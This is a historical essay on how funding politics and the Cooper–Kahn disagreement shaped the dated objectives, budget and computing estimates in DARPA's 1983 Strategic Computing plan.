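# How funding politics shaped the timelines in DARPA's 1983 Strategic Computing plan

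## What was the Strategic Computing plan, and who decided on its money?

Strategic Computing was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA; ARPA until 1972), the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. It ran from 1983 to 1993 and aimed to develop machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, follow spoken and written English, and reason about a situation. Its founding document, *Strategic Computing*, is dated 28 October 1983, four weeks into the government's fiscal year 1984. In it, DARPA proposed to build a broad base of this technology over about ten years, gave fiscal years for the main capabilities, and named three military applications to demonstrate them: an autonomous vehicle, a pilot's associate (a computer assistant for fighter pilots), and a battle management system for an aircraft carrier group.

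DARPA drew the program as a stack of layers. The bottom layer was infrastructure, the networks, research machines and chip-making services that laboratories would share. The next layers up were microelectronics, new computer designs, and "intelligent" functions such as vision, speech and language. Military applications were at the top. The general chips, computer designs and software in the middle made up what DARPA called the technology base. Each layer was meant to supply the technology that the layer above it required. For example, a self-driving vehicle needs vision, vision needs computers in which many processors work at once, and those computers need better chips. DARPA called this "pull". A program can also "push", by funding general technology and letting the uses follow. The two men most responsible for Strategic Computing disagreed about which approach it should take.

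The budget followed the same layers. DARPA gave these costs for the first three fiscal years, in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Technology base | 26 | 50 | 83 |
| Infrastructure | 16 | 27 | 36 |
| Program support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 |

The military applications, which were the reason for the program, account for $48 million of the $295 million, or about a sixth. More than half goes to the technology base. DARPA expected the applications' share to grow quickly in the late 1980s, but the 1983 table showed mainly a computing research program with some weapons work. The agency gave no figures for fiscal 1987 and 1988, noting that progress would determine them. It still estimated the five-year cost at about $600 million, which leaves roughly $305 million for those two years.

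Robert Kahn conceived the program. He directed DARPA's computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), from 1979 to 1985. An electrical engineer, he had earlier helped design the ARPANET, the agency's computer network, and then worked out with Vinton Cerf the protocols on which the Internet runs.

Robert Cooper, also an electrical engineer, won support for the plan. He had a doctorate from MIT and had overseen laser weapons and military space programs at the Pentagon before running NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. After two years in the satellite business, he became DARPA's director in July 1981 and agreed to stay for exactly four years.

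### How DARPA got its money

DARPA's money came one year at a time. The agency drew up a request, the Secretary of Defense's staff reviewed it, and the president sent it to Congress as part of the defense budget. Congress then had to pass both an authorization act, which approves programs and limits their funding, and an appropriation act, which provides the money. The two could pass months apart and well after the fiscal year had started. For fiscal 1971, the authorization act dates from 7 October 1970, according to the federal code notes reprinted on the website CustomsMobile. The U.S. Congress' *Department of Defense Appropriation Act, 1971* (1971) is dated 11 January 1971, when less than six months of the fiscal year remained. A ten-year plan therefore needed ten pairs of these laws, and in October 1983 Congress had not yet approved any funding for the years when most of the promised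 capabilities were due.

Cooper knew the Pentagon's part of this process from an earlier job. He told the historian Norberg (1993), in *An Interview with Robert S. Cooper*, that in the early 1970s John Foster, the department's head of research and engineering, would go through the entire research and procurement budget line by line with twenty or more assistant directors. The armed services and the assistant directors made recommendations, and Foster decided. DARPA's director had much the same rank as the assistant directors, who had no authority over DARPA's programs.

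By 1981 Cooper was director of DARPA and, as he explained in an interview with DARPA (2007), also an assistant secretary of defense and a member of the Defense Resources Board. On the board he could see how the department divided its research money and make his case to the secretary in person. He recalled that at his first meeting, Secretary Caspar Weinberger announced that President Reagan meant to double the defense budget within three years. Cooper was speaking more than twenty years later and his memory is not perfect (he twice calls the AI program the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defense program of the same period), but his seat on the board is well established. He was probably better placed than most DARPA directors to get money from the Pentagon.

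Congress was harder to win over. It passed Reagan's first increase in defense spending within months of his inauguration but increasingly contested the later ones, while a bipartisan group of reformers in both chambers campaigned against military waste. DARPA's budget was small by Pentagon standards, at $576 million of the $15.3 billion for defense research and development in 1981. But the Strategic Computing plan was large for DARPA's computing office, IPTO. It called for $150 million a year by fiscal 1986, when IPTO's entire budget in 1982 was $82 million.

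The Pentagon numbers its research and development money by how close the work is to a finished weapon. Category 6.1 is research. Category 6.2 is exploratory development, in which engineers try out a research idea for a possible use, and 6.3 and 6.4 cover advanced and engineering development. Researchers fought over these categories. A laboratory that wanted to study how machines might understand a sentence wanted 6.1 money, but a program manager who had to show results to Congress had reasons to prefer 6.2.

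### Why computing research had to justify itself

IPTO opened in 1962, and in the 1960s all of its funding was 6.1, the budget category for basic research. Most of it went to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, recalled that his group at Carnegie Mellon told the agency in general terms what they planned, then did what they thought right once they had the money. A large MIT project on shared computing spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). J.C.R. Licklider, IPTO's first director, maintained that AI was central to DARPA's mission because advanced command-and-control systems would depend on it. But according to the council, the leading researchers could regard their work in the first ten to fifteen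 years as essentially free of immediate applications.

The Vietnam War ended this arrangement. Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana thought the Defense Department was out of control and should stick to its main business. He added a provision to the defense legislation for 1970 that barred the department from funding basic research and let it pay only for work that led directly to military uses. Congress repealed the Mansfield Amendment a year later, but the Pentagon had already rewritten its policies to match and left them in place. In 1972, the word "Defense" was added to the agency's name.

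Larry Roberts, who directed IPTO in those years, later said that his office had to produce far more paperwork as a result, and to add development projects so that it could defend the whole package. In its formal submissions to Congress on AI, it stressed the possible impact of the work and played down the theory. Roberts did not say that the submissions were false, and choosing what to emphasize is very different from inventing a date. But a decade before Strategic Computing, IPTO was already describing AI differently to Congress than to its researchers.

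George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, brought the pressure inside the agency. He asked six questions about every proposal: what current practice could not do, where the technology stood, what was new in the idea, how one would measure success, what the milestones and "mid-term exams" were, and how he would know that the researchers were making progress. Later versions of the list are longer, but every version includes the exams. In his interview with DARPA (2007), Heilmeier added questions about cost, duration, risk and the difference a success would make to national security. DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism*, the agency's current official version, has eight questions.

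Heilmeier enforced the questions by reading and commenting on every "DARPA order," the last document before the agency released money, which needed the director's signature. He told DARPA that some of his predecessors had stopped reading the orders before signing them. Some universities resented his scrutiny, and one visitor told him that his job was to get the money to the researchers, not to ask for results. Heilmeier insisted on results because he had to defend the budget before Congress, where some members preferred to move research money into weapons systems. He regularly told members what had gone wrong in the past year as well as what had gone right. The Pentagon's legislative staff objected, but he believed that this won him credibility.

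Kahn, who had joined DARPA in 1972, did well under this regime. He and Heilmeier had been graduate students together, and his network projects had visible military uses. AI did worse. When DARPA's speech recognition program missed its benchmarks, Heilmeier cut its funding drastically. The 1983 plan again set numerical targets for speech. Such milestones helped to get a program past a skeptical director or committee, but they also gave later skeptics grounds for ending it. An office that remembered the speech cut had reason both to promise impressive results and to limit its promises to what it could deliver.

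The change shows in IPTO's accounts. At the beginning of the 1970s, about 60 percent of its money went to basic research and 40 percent to applied work. By fiscal 1980, basic research was down to 42 percent. Cooper blamed the decline of basic research on expensive prototypes such as the stealth aircraft. That may well be right for DARPA as a whole, but IPTO built no aircraft, so Heilmeier's demand for applications is the likelier cause of the shift there.

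Heilmeier had also held IPTO's total budget flat, and Kahn agreed to take over the office in 1979 only if the budget would grow. Robert Fossum, who had succeeded Heilmeier as DARPA's director and was less pessimistic about AI, accepted at once. As a result, the budget reached $82 million in 1982. Kahn wanted a good deal more, above all for basic research, but he now had to ask for it in a funding system that had come to require applications and milestones over the previous ten years.

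### What an expert system was, and why it impressed people

By 1983 AI researchers could show funders expert systems, which are programs that reason with if-then rules taken from human specialists. A programmer interviews, say, a locomotive mechanic and writes down what the mechanic knows as rules. A simplified rule might be: "If the engine turns over but will not start, and fuel is reaching it, then check the ignition." The program compares the facts of a case with the "if" part of each rule. When they match, it adds the "then" part to the facts and repeats the process until it reaches a diagnosis or no more rules apply.

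An expert system differed from ordinary software in two ways. It could list the rules it had used, so a user could see how it had reached its answer. Its rules were also kept separate from the code that applied them, so someone could add or change a rule without rewriting the program. DARPA emphasized the second point and illustrated it with a story from a recent war. One side had a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. Its opponents, who owned the same radar, sent in planes in groups of four that fanned out in different directions as they came over the horizon. The radar wavered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could make it. Programmers at home had to write and test new software, then have it flown to the radar sites, which took several days even as a crash program. DARPA suggested that users could adapt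 far more quickly with an expert system. That holds for a surprise that someone on the spot can put into words as a rule, as in this case, but it is less clear how the rules would help with one that nobody yet understands.

The idea carried weight in Washington mainly because working programs already existed, and unlike the open-ended research of the 1960s, they did jobs a congressman could recognize. DARPA listed programs for diagnosing diseases, analyzing electronic warfare signals, assessing geological sites, interpreting oil-well measurements and maintaining locomotives. Another helped with air operations on carriers, and a rule-based system was already aboard the USS *Carl Vinson*.

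DARPA claimed more for expert systems than its list of programs supports. It called their progress perhaps the most stunning of all recent advances, and it wrote that methods for mechanizing "practical knowledge, common sense, and expert knowledge" had solidified. But every program it named worked in a narrow specialty, where an expert can say what matters and the cases resemble one another. None demonstrated common sense, and a vehicle crossing unfamiliar country or a computer advising an admiral in battle would need a great deal of it. DARPA did acknowledge a related difficulty. The slowest part of building an expert system was getting the specialist to explain what he knew and putting it into a form the computer could use, and the agency planned to concentrate its expert-system research there.

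## Which capabilities did the plan date, and how were the dates worked out?

DARPA set four dated objectives for each of three abilities in which it thought researchers had already made considerable progress: vision, speech, and understanding ordinary language. The dates are US fiscal years, which end in September, so the earliest objectives were due by the end of September 1986, less than three years after the plan came out, and the last by the end of September 1993.

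| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Model and recognize simple terrain with crude objects | Recognize words from a 100-word vocabulary, for one known speaker, in severe noise and moderate stress | Interfaces that understand some commands, questions and data entries |
| 1988 | Recognize landmarks in simple terrain and match them with a map | Recognize sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary with a moderately restricted grammar, adapting to the speaker, in low noise and stress | Understand text on one subject, such as paragraph-length intelligence on air threats |
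| 1989 | | Recognize connected speech from any speaker, with 200 words and a strict grammar, in severe noise and high stress | |
| 1990 | Match landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain, using rich descriptions of objects | | A planning assistant that converses with its user about a task |
| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment | Recognize sentences from any speaker, with 10,000 words and natural grammar, in moderate noise and low stress | |
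| 1993 | | | A system for several users that gathers, analyzes and explains information, supports planning and understands streams of text |

The vocabulary in the speech column grows from 100 words to 1,000 and then drops to 200 because DARPA was planning for two kinds of user. A fighter pilot needs few words, but the computer has to recognize them through a face mask, in noise of up to 115 decibels, from someone whose voice changes under stress. The objectives for 1986 and 1989 fit the pilot. The objectives for 1988 and 1992 fit a naval commander's staff, who work somewhere quieter but want to speak in whole sentences. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA set many of its benchmarks with the applications in mind. The vision objectives similarly serve the vehicle, and the language objectives serve battle management.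 The paper's example of 500 words in a noisy place does not match the 1983 list, which has 200.

The objectives are much vaguer than their dates. For speech, DARPA gave vocabulary sizes but no error rates, so a system that got half its thousand words wrong would arguably satisfy the wording for 1988. The vision objectives contain no numbers at all. A chart in an appendix clarifies them slightly by describing "simple terrain" as smooth ground with few obstacles and complex terrain as rough ground with many. DARPA gave one accuracy figure, 95 percent, for a program that would sort military text and retrieve information from it, but left that figure out of the dated list.

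The body of the plan has no dated list for expert systems, although all three military applications depended on them. Instead, DARPA gave a final size of 30,000 rules, with the computer applying 12,000 of them for each second of real time and running at up to five times real speed. The accompanying chart dates this speed to 1993 at the latest, according to *Strategic Computing* (2002), a study by the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. At five times real speed, a computer could simulate 100 seconds of a battle in 20, so a commander could test a plan before acting on it.

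DARPA's charts show the steps for the military applications from 1984 to 1993, alongside related armed services projects. In line with the vision objectives, the vehicle would make local movements over smooth ground in 1986, navigate by landmarks in 1988, cross rough ground in 1990 and scout in 1992. DARPA would develop the pilot's associate in increments, first in flight simulators with combat pilots and eventually aboard research aircraft. The battle management chart starts with rudimentary help in planning air strikes and progresses to a system that could evaluate strike plans, with two expert systems cooperating to assess threats.

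### From a weapon to a computing requirement

DARPA set its technical targets by working down from the top layer of its plan, starting with the choice of applications. Each application had to promise a major gain in defense and demand "aggressive but feasible" performance from at least one of the machine abilities. Together, the applications had to involve the Army, Navy and Air Force. They also had to test the technology at a realistic scale, because a system that works in the laboratory may behave differently when it is larger.

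The planners then listed the functions the application needed. For each function, they looked for a laboratory program that already did something similar and estimated how much computing the job would take in the field. These estimates became the requirements for computers and chips. Finally, the planners coordinated the schedules so that each component would be ready when the layer above needed it.

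For the vehicle, for example, DARPA imagined a scout that could drive itself up to 50 kilometers across country at up to 60 kilometers an hour. It would plan a route from digital terrain data, revise the route as its sensors picked up obstacles, fix its position by landmarks, and identify targets when it arrived. DARPA divided these tasks between an expert system for navigation and a vision system.

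For navigation, DARPA estimated that the computer would need about 6,500 rules and would have to apply 7,000 rules a second. Expert systems in 1983 had about 2,000 rules on average and applied 50 to 100 a second, so the number of rules had to grow about threefold and the speed 70 to 140 times. A vehicle traveling at 60 kilometers an hour covers nearly 17 meters a second, so the computer would apply about 420 rules per meter. If a 1983 expert system had applied as many rules per meter, the vehicle could only have traveled at less than one kilometer an hour.

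Applying a single rule could take tens of thousands of machine instructions, so seven thousand rules a second could mean 70 million instructions a second or more. By DARPA's account, the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. A conventional or "von Neumann" computer has one processor, which carries out one instruction at a time. The vehicle's other job needed much more computing power than navigation did.

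DARPA made similar estimates for the other functions. The last column compares them with those 30 to 40 million instructions a second.

| Function | Application | Instructions a second | Multiple of the most powerful conventional computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in the cockpit | Pilot's associate | 40 million | about 1 |
| Natural language | Battle management | 1 billion | 25–33 |
| Expert systems with 20,000 rules | Battle management | 10 billion | 250–330 |
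| Speech with 10,000 words | Battle management | 20 billion | 500–670 |
| Vision | Autonomous vehicle | 10–100 billion | 250–3,300 |

These requirements differ sharply between the early and late objectives. For the cockpit speech system, fast enough computers already existed, and the hardware problem was fitting one into a fighter. The first language system would combine existing techniques and extend them only slightly. By contrast, the speech and vision objectives for 1992 required computers hundreds or thousands of times faster than any conventional machine. The computers in the vehicle also had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet, weigh less than 200 to 500 pounds and use less than a kilowatt of power. DARPA estimated that size, weight and power would have to shrink by a factor of ten to ten thousand.

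### The rover in the corridor

DARPA started its vision estimate from a university experiment and gave enough detail for anyone to redo the calculation. In the experiment, a "corridor rover" used a vision program to steer past obstacles indoors. It analyzed the scene, moved one meter, and repeated this. The computing took 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, per meter.

A person walking covers a meter in about 0.7 seconds. For the rover to keep up, its computer would have had to run about 1,300 times faster, which DARPA rounded to "3 orders of magnitude." A vehicle traveling at 60 kilometers an hour covers a meter in 0.06 seconds, which would have required a computer 15,000 times faster.

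DARPA wanted 1 trillion operations a second for the vehicle's long-range objectives. It said machines of reasonable cost reached less than 100 million, so the gap was at least 10,000-fold.

DARPA also said that advances in electronics would speed up single-processor machines by 20 to 30 percent a year "at most." If speed grows by a fraction *g* each year, closing a 10,000-fold gap takes ln(10,000) / ln(1 + *g*) years. Counting from 1983, that is 35 years at 30 percent (2018) and about 50 years at 20 percent (2033). DARPA dated its last vision objective to fiscal 1992. To reach a trillion operations by then, speed would have had to multiply by about 2.8 every year for nine years.

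DARPA acknowledged that single processors would not be fast enough, so it was counting on parallel computers, in which many processors share one problem. Nine years of growth at 20 to 30 percent a year would make a single processor 5 to 11 times faster, so parallelism had to supply the rest, a factor of roughly 1,000 to 2,000. DARPA planned general-purpose machines with 1,000 processors. These would supply about the needed factor, but only if each processor were as fast as a whole computer of its day and the processors almost never waited for one another.

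Real parallel machines lose time in both ways. DARPA's example of a useful result was a machine with 100 processors that ran 50 times as fast as a single processor. The losses can grow with the number of processors, because some steps of a program have to wait for earlier ones. If such steps make up 1 percent of the work, a thousand processors can run the program at most about 90 times as fast as one.

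The early stages of computer vision are easy to divide among many processors, because the same simple operation is performed on every small patch of an image. DARPA also planned special arrays for this work, in which data pass through a grid of simple processors. It wanted them to perform a billion operations a second by 1986 and a trillion by the end of a decade. The later stages, such as working out that a collection of patches is a tree and that the tree is the one marked on the map, are much harder to divide up. DARPA intended to begin with the early stages and extend its parallel programs to the later ones as it came to understand them.

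Very little of this existed in 1983. The few commercial machines with more than one processor had only a handful, and DARPA described practical experience with experimental ones as "still very limited." Existing programming languages generally did not suit highly parallel machines, which also still needed compilers to translate programs for them, tools for finding errors, and a way to divide the work among processors.

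Even so, speed was probably a smaller problem than software. Existing vision software recognized objects only in very specific settings, and running a corridor program 15,000 times faster would not make it work elsewhere. The vehicle needed software that could cope with shadows, half-hidden objects and unfamiliar angles, and could tell an obstacle from a landmark or a target. DARPA listed these as advances that researchers had yet to make. It could estimate how fast a computer would have to run an existing program, but it had no way to calculate how long these advances would take, and did not claim to.

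### Different figures for the same vehicle

DARPA's figures for the vehicle are inconsistent. Its description of the vehicle puts the computing for vision at 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, but its section on vision gives 1 trillion, and its section on chips gives "better than" 10 billion for certain autonomous vehicles. DARPA also apparently printed the improvement factor as 10<sup>6</sup>, a million, although the speeds in the sentences just before it imply a factor of at least 10,000.

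Much of the disagreement between the figures disappears if they have different starting points. Many AI researchers worked on Lisp machines, computers designed for AI's main programming language. DARPA put their speed at a little over a million instructions a second, and a trillion is about a million times that. If the rover's computer was about as fast as a Lisp machine, multiplying its speed by 15,000, for a vehicle at 60 kilometers an hour, gives about 15 billion instructions a second, within the range of 10 to 100 billion. The trillion would then allow for the more complex scenes and additional tasks that DARPA expected later. This is a reconstruction, since DARPA did not show its calculations, but it fits the numbers well.

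Hasty editing may explain the rest. DARPA took the plan through several drafts in 1983, and perhaps nobody checked the sections against one another. Roland and Shiman recount that Lynn Conway, a leading figure in chip design who directed the new program, oversaw one critical revision while Kahn was in the hospital.

For the date, it hardly matters which figure is right:

| Basis of the estimate | Increase needed | Years at 20–30 percent a year | Yearly increase needed to reach it by 1992 |
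|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion, against 40 million in the most powerful computers | 250-fold | 21–30 | 1.8 times |
| 1 trillion, against 100 million in machines of reasonable cost | 10,000-fold | 35–50 | 2.8 times |
| The printed factor | 1,000,000-fold | 53–76 | 4.6 times |

Even with the lowest requirement and the fastest existing computer, ordinary progress would have missed the date by more than a decade, so every version needed parallel machines.

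### Where the years came from

These calculations give amounts of computing but no years, which DARPA set by "interlocking" its schedules. It matched the timelines for the applications to those for vision, speech and expert systems, and matched those to the timelines for new computers. DARPA said this planning framework "derives realistic, near-term application goals from credible technology developments" while also using the applications to stretch the technology.

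Interlocking the schedules would catch a 1988 vehicle demonstration that needed a vision system due in 1990, but it only tests whether the dates are consistent with each other. If DARPA had moved every date by five years, the schedules would have interlocked just as well. To show that 1992 was likely, DARPA would have needed an estimate of how fast parallel computers and vision software would improve. The only general growth rate it gave was the 20 to 30 percent for single processors, and at that rate a requirement of a trillion operations would not be met until 2018 at the earliest. In effect, 1992 was a deadline for computer designers and vision researchers, set without any calculation showing that they would meet it.

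The spacing of the dates also makes them look more like regular checkpoints in a program whose length DARPA had already chosen. The vision objectives come at exact two-year intervals, and the objectives for seeing, listening and reading all start in fiscal 1986 and finish in 1992 or 1993, near the end of the ten-year program. These are very different problems, and it would be surprising if their natural rates of progress all fitted the same decade so neatly. Cooper wanted such checkpoints, and Kahn had doubts about them.

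The Good Science Project views the scheduling more favorably. It says the planners understood very well how quickly computers were improving and planned the applications around the progress they expected. For example, the developers of the pilot's associate expected to move their software onto parallel machines from another part of the program around 1990. The program's leaders thought that by 1993 small computers would run such a system in real time with capacity to spare.

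The pace of hardware improvement is a fair defense of the date for the pilot's associate. According to the Good Science Project, the associate needed a computer only about ten times more powerful, and at 30 percent a year even single processors improve tenfold in about nine years. (In 1983 DARPA estimated that the associate's rules would have to run perhaps 100 times faster, which would take 18 years at that rate.) The vehicle's vision system needed at least 250 times the speed of the best conventional computer. It also needed software that nobody knew how to write, so even a correct hardware forecast gave little basis for the vision dates.

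The applications also began at roughly the same time as the research they depended on. Cooper thought waiting was too risky politically for DARPA. So a manager who needed a faster computer or a better speech program by a certain date had to rely on colleagues elsewhere in DARPA to develop it. According to the Good Science Project, the manager had no direct power over those colleagues' priorities.

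Roland and Shiman argue that if an application's managers could count on new technology arriving on time, the research behind it could hardly be very challenging. Otherwise they needed a fallback, and falling back on ordinary technology turned the project into plain engineering. A July 1983 draft had acknowledged that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs," and Roland and Shiman point out that nobody can predict when one will come. *Strategic computing at DARPA*, an assessment in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, accepts the program as basically sound but names "overscheduling" as a possible flaw.

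That word fits the vision objectives better than the cockpit vocabulary. DARPA could start from working programs and existing computers to recognize 100 words from a known speaker, though it had to solve problems of noise and size. For reconnaissance in a changing environment, it had to assume success in parallel hardware, parallel programming and general-purpose vision, each depending on the one before. The plan presents both objectives in the same format and doesn't indicate that the speech date is much safer than the vision date.

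### The dates beside the money

DARPA dated capabilities up to 1993 but gave yearly cost figures only up to 1986. The three easiest of the twelve objectives fall within those years. Three more fall in fiscal 1988, one of the two years for which the cost table gives no figure. The other six come after the five years that the $600 million estimate covered. They include fully conversational planning, driving over rough ground, and speech with a 10,000-word vocabulary.

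DARPA explained that it had based the general scale of spending on the number of research communities it needed, not on instructions per second. Judging by earlier efforts such as computer networking and personal computing, it assumed that each new technology needs a community of at least 100 professionals working for eight to ten years. It wanted about ten such communities for the technology and five to ten for applications, which meant at least 1,500 to 2,000 people. DARPA put the cost at close to $150 million a year around the program's peak, or $75,000 to $100,000 a person if the communities stayed at their minimum size. It said that a separate estimate, based on the work planned for the first years, gave a consistent result.

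The $600 million figure agrees with this, since it leaves about $150 million a year for 1987 and 1988. A later chapter appears to put the same five years at about $500 million, which would leave only about $100 million a year. That seems too low, because DARPA expected spending on the technology base to peak in those two years and spending on the whole program to peak around 1990. The $500 million is probably an error, and Roland and Shiman also give about $600 million.

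DARPA therefore worked out its technical requirements from the applications and its budget from the number of researchers, and it never connected the two. It did not estimate how adding or removing a hundred researchers would change when a vision system arrived. In 1982 Kahn had suggested spending $225 million a year, 50% more than the plan's $150 million. Members of Congress could not have learned from the plan how the smaller budget affected the 1992 objectives, or how a further cut would affect them.

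## Why did Cooper want dates and weapons in the plan, and why did Kahn resist?

Kahn's first written proposal, from September 1982, apparently had no dated objectives and left military applications mostly to a later program. The plan DARPA issued thirteen months later included both because Cooper had insisted on them. Roland and Shiman, who had the drafts and interviewed both men in the 1990s, give the fullest account.

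### What Kahn wanted the money for

When Kahn took over IPTO in 1979, he thought that three fields were ready for large advances: microelectronics, parallel computers and AI. Manufacturers were learning to put 10,000 to 100,000 transistors on a chip, and he believed that university researchers would fall behind without access to this technology. Parallel computers looked promising because the fastest conventional ones were nearing a limit, as signals take time to travel along wires and tightly packed switches overheat. AI had disappointed its early enthusiasts, but many in the field blamed weak computers, and better ones seemed to be on the way. Nilsson (2013), in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, also describes expert systems and speech and image understanding as showing great promise by the early 1980s, though he was a Stanford AI researcher and so not a neutral judge.

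Kahn also wanted to reverse a long decline in the government's share of computing research funding. By Roland and Shiman's figures, the government funded about two-thirds of the country's computer-related research in the 1950s and 15 percent by the time he took office. Companies had their own laboratories, but they preferred work that would bring in revenue within three to five years.

Kahn also wanted to support his fellow researchers. Roland and Shiman write that he conceived the program as "a source of patronage for his professional family." Newell claimed that he and his fellow AI researchers had in effect run IPTO, with Kahn as their agent in Washington. Kahn may still have been right about the three fields, but many who agreed with him could expect DARPA funding to work on them.

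Soon after he became director, Cooper asked his staff for new ideas. In the autumn of 1981 Kahn proposed a large increase in computing research. Cooper liked the proposal partly because he wanted DARPA to work more closely with industry. At least 80 percent of NASA's budget went to companies, compared with about half of DARPA's, and most of DARPA's computing money went to universities. Cooper thought this produced too many paper studies and too few practical applications.

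Before committing himself, Cooper toured the country with Kahn to sound out researchers and executives. The researchers were enthusiastic, but the executives were not, and Cooper later complained that the executives "had no vision." Roland and Shiman find the executives' reluctance hard to explain, since companies were forming research consortia at the time, including one in which 40 American firms joined to pay for semiconductor research at universities. Roland and Shiman suspect that the executives were worried about antitrust law and government red tape. Cooper concluded that DARPA itself would have to move university research into industry, and he asked Kahn for a written proposal.

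### The first draft, September 1982

In his paper "A Defense Program in Supercomputation from Microelectronics to Artificial Intelligence for the 1990's," Kahn asked for six years of funding, starting at $15 million or $30 million in fiscal 1983 and rising to $225 million in fiscal 1988. The total was between $648 million and $730 million.

Kahn's draft listed sixteen AI topics in three categories, starting with those most ready for development. The first category included programs that let people question a computer in ordinary language, the second included speech understanding, and the third included image understanding. Work on the second category would start a year or so after the first, and work on the third would start last. The draft appears to have contained no other scheduling, based on Roland and Shiman's account.

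Kahn called these topics "generic applications." A generic speech program, for example, would be a tool anyone could adapt to a particular job. He also listed "specific applications," including a pilot's assistant, so his first draft already contained at least one of the later military applications. But he expected only one or two to gather enough momentum within six years, and most of the money for them would come afterwards. Roland and Shiman suspect that Kahn used the word "applications" for AI research to please Cooper, who was already pressing him to name some.

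Kahn's position, known as technology push, was that general advances would certainly lead to military uses, but that nobody could say in advance which uses or when. He liked to compare research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose leaders could not have described the West before they crossed it. He argued that a research manager has to follow up surprises and drop dead ends as results come in, which a schedule drawn up at the start makes harder.

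Kahn's work on the ARPANET was better evidence than the analogy. DARPA had built the network largely so that researchers could share distant computers, but its users came to value it mainly for e-mail. If DARPA had needed to name the network's main application in advance and set a date for it, it would probably have named the wrong one.

Push, however, gives a funder little basis for judging the work. Under what Cooper called a "level of effort activity," the favored laboratories submitted budgets every year, and IPTO criticized the budgets and sometimes rewrote them in terms that Congress wanted to hear. This steady income let the laboratories train students and pursue promising ideas for years. But an outsider had no way to tell whether the funding was too high or too low, or when the work should stop.

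### Cooper's case for applications

Cooper asked Kahn how anyone would know that the program should cost $600 million rather than $700 million, and what the extra $100 million would buy. The phrase "technology base" meant little to people outside computing, but they could judge an application, since a commander would either have a useful new system or not. Cooper also wanted target dates, with milestones to show whether the work was on course.

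Cooper had reason to think Congress would want the same. After reading the first draft, he discussed the idea privately with influential members of Congress and their aides. They liked it but told him that getting hundreds of millions of dollars in new money would require a clear and forceful proposal. He also consulted his superior, Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research. DeLauer asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to study military uses of the new computers, and DARPA paid for the study. The study was meant to win support within the Pentagon and identify the defense applications that Kahn had largely left out. The panel did not report until December 1984, more than a year after DARPA had chosen its applications.

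Cooper also had an argument that did not depend on Congress. In *Dr. Robert Cooper* (2007), DARPA's official interview with him, he recalled that ten or fifteen years of progress in AI had not reached military systems. DARPA therefore required many of its development contracts to include both a company and a university. Cooper said this got the technology off the campuses and taught academics to finish something by a set time and at a set price.

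Kahn and his colleagues believed that Cooper was importing a management style from NASA, where the Apollo program had started with a fixed goal and worked back to a schedule. They thought this suited Apollo because its engineers were applying known capabilities to a new problem, whereas machine vision still needed inventions. Even in engineering, schedules could be partly for show. Roland and Shiman note that PERT, the Navy's famous charting method for its Polaris missile, did more to sell that program to Congress than to manage it.

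Applications did not answer Cooper's question about the price either, because DARPA still based the final budget on the number of researchers.

Cooper and Kahn disagreed less than this may suggest. Kahn expected and wanted applications, and objected only to specifying them in advance and saying when they would arrive. When he read Roland and Shiman's account in 1995, he told them that the disagreement had been less a dispute than "a failure to come to a meeting of the minds."

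### The second draft and its two charts

Kahn conceded a good deal in his next version, "Strategic Computing and Survivability," completed in May 1983. He now described a ten-year program in two phases, the second of which would produce a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an autonomous underwater vehicle. He called it "an engineering development program" and limited universities to 25 to 30 percent of the money.

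He also included dated milestones, mostly for hardware. DARPA would have a computer with 100 processors in 1985 and one with 1,000 in 1987. Lisp machines would run ten times faster by 1986, and signal processors would reach a trillion operations a second by 1990.

For AI, he gave vocabulary sizes and an accuracy rate but no years. Computers would recognize 10,000 spoken words in an office and 500 in a very noisy place such as a cockpit. (The Good Science Project may have taken its 500-word example from this draft.) Computers would also identify military equipment a mile away with 90 percent accuracy.

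In October, DARPA did almost the reverse, giving its AI objectives target years but no accuracy figures, and cutting the 500-word vocabulary for noisy places to 200. It may simply have decided that accuracy figures were premature, but the changes made the objectives harder to check as well as easier to announce.

The May draft also contained the first versions of two charts, one of which was the stack of layers that became known as the Strategic Computing pyramid. Kahn placed his "major goals" above the military applications in the stack. These goals were a new class of intelligent computers and a strong technology base.

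The other chart showed the same work as a timeline, from definition and experimental development through testing to demonstration and "transition," DARPA's word for handing a technology over to its users. Roland and Shiman credit this chart to Charles Buffalano, later Cooper's deputy, working with Kahn and another DARPA manager, Craig Fields. They think the two charts hid the disagreement without settling it, since researchers could look at the pyramid and Congress could look at the timeline.

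The same components appear in both charts, so Roland and Shiman's description of them as incompatible seems too strong. The difference matters when a component is late. On the pyramid, a late vision system holds up the vehicle above it, while on the timeline the vehicle has a demonstration date, and its builders have to use whatever vision system exists by then. DARPA needed a rule for such cases, but Roland and Shiman point out that even the final plan did not explain how DARPA would coordinate the layers.

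### Conway's rewrite

Cooper still thought Kahn's draft would not persuade Congress. In August 1983 Lynn Conway joined DARPA from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. She had helped the engineer Carver Mead turn his ideas about chip design into a standard method, and had tested it in a course at MIT. Her students sent their designs to California electronically and received working chips within weeks. Cooper admired her ability to organize people around an idea and get it into use. When Kahn went into the hospital for elective surgery, Cooper asked her to turn the draft into a plan that Congress would support.

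It is unclear exactly what Cooper asked for. Kahn recalled that his deputy, Duane Adams, visited him in the hospital and said that Conway was to "crispen up" the document. On his next visit, Adams said that Cooper thought the document was terrible and wanted Conway to start from scratch. Conway understood her orders as a "clear and reset," which fits the second report. Cooper may have changed his mind between the visits, or Adams may have softened the message at first.

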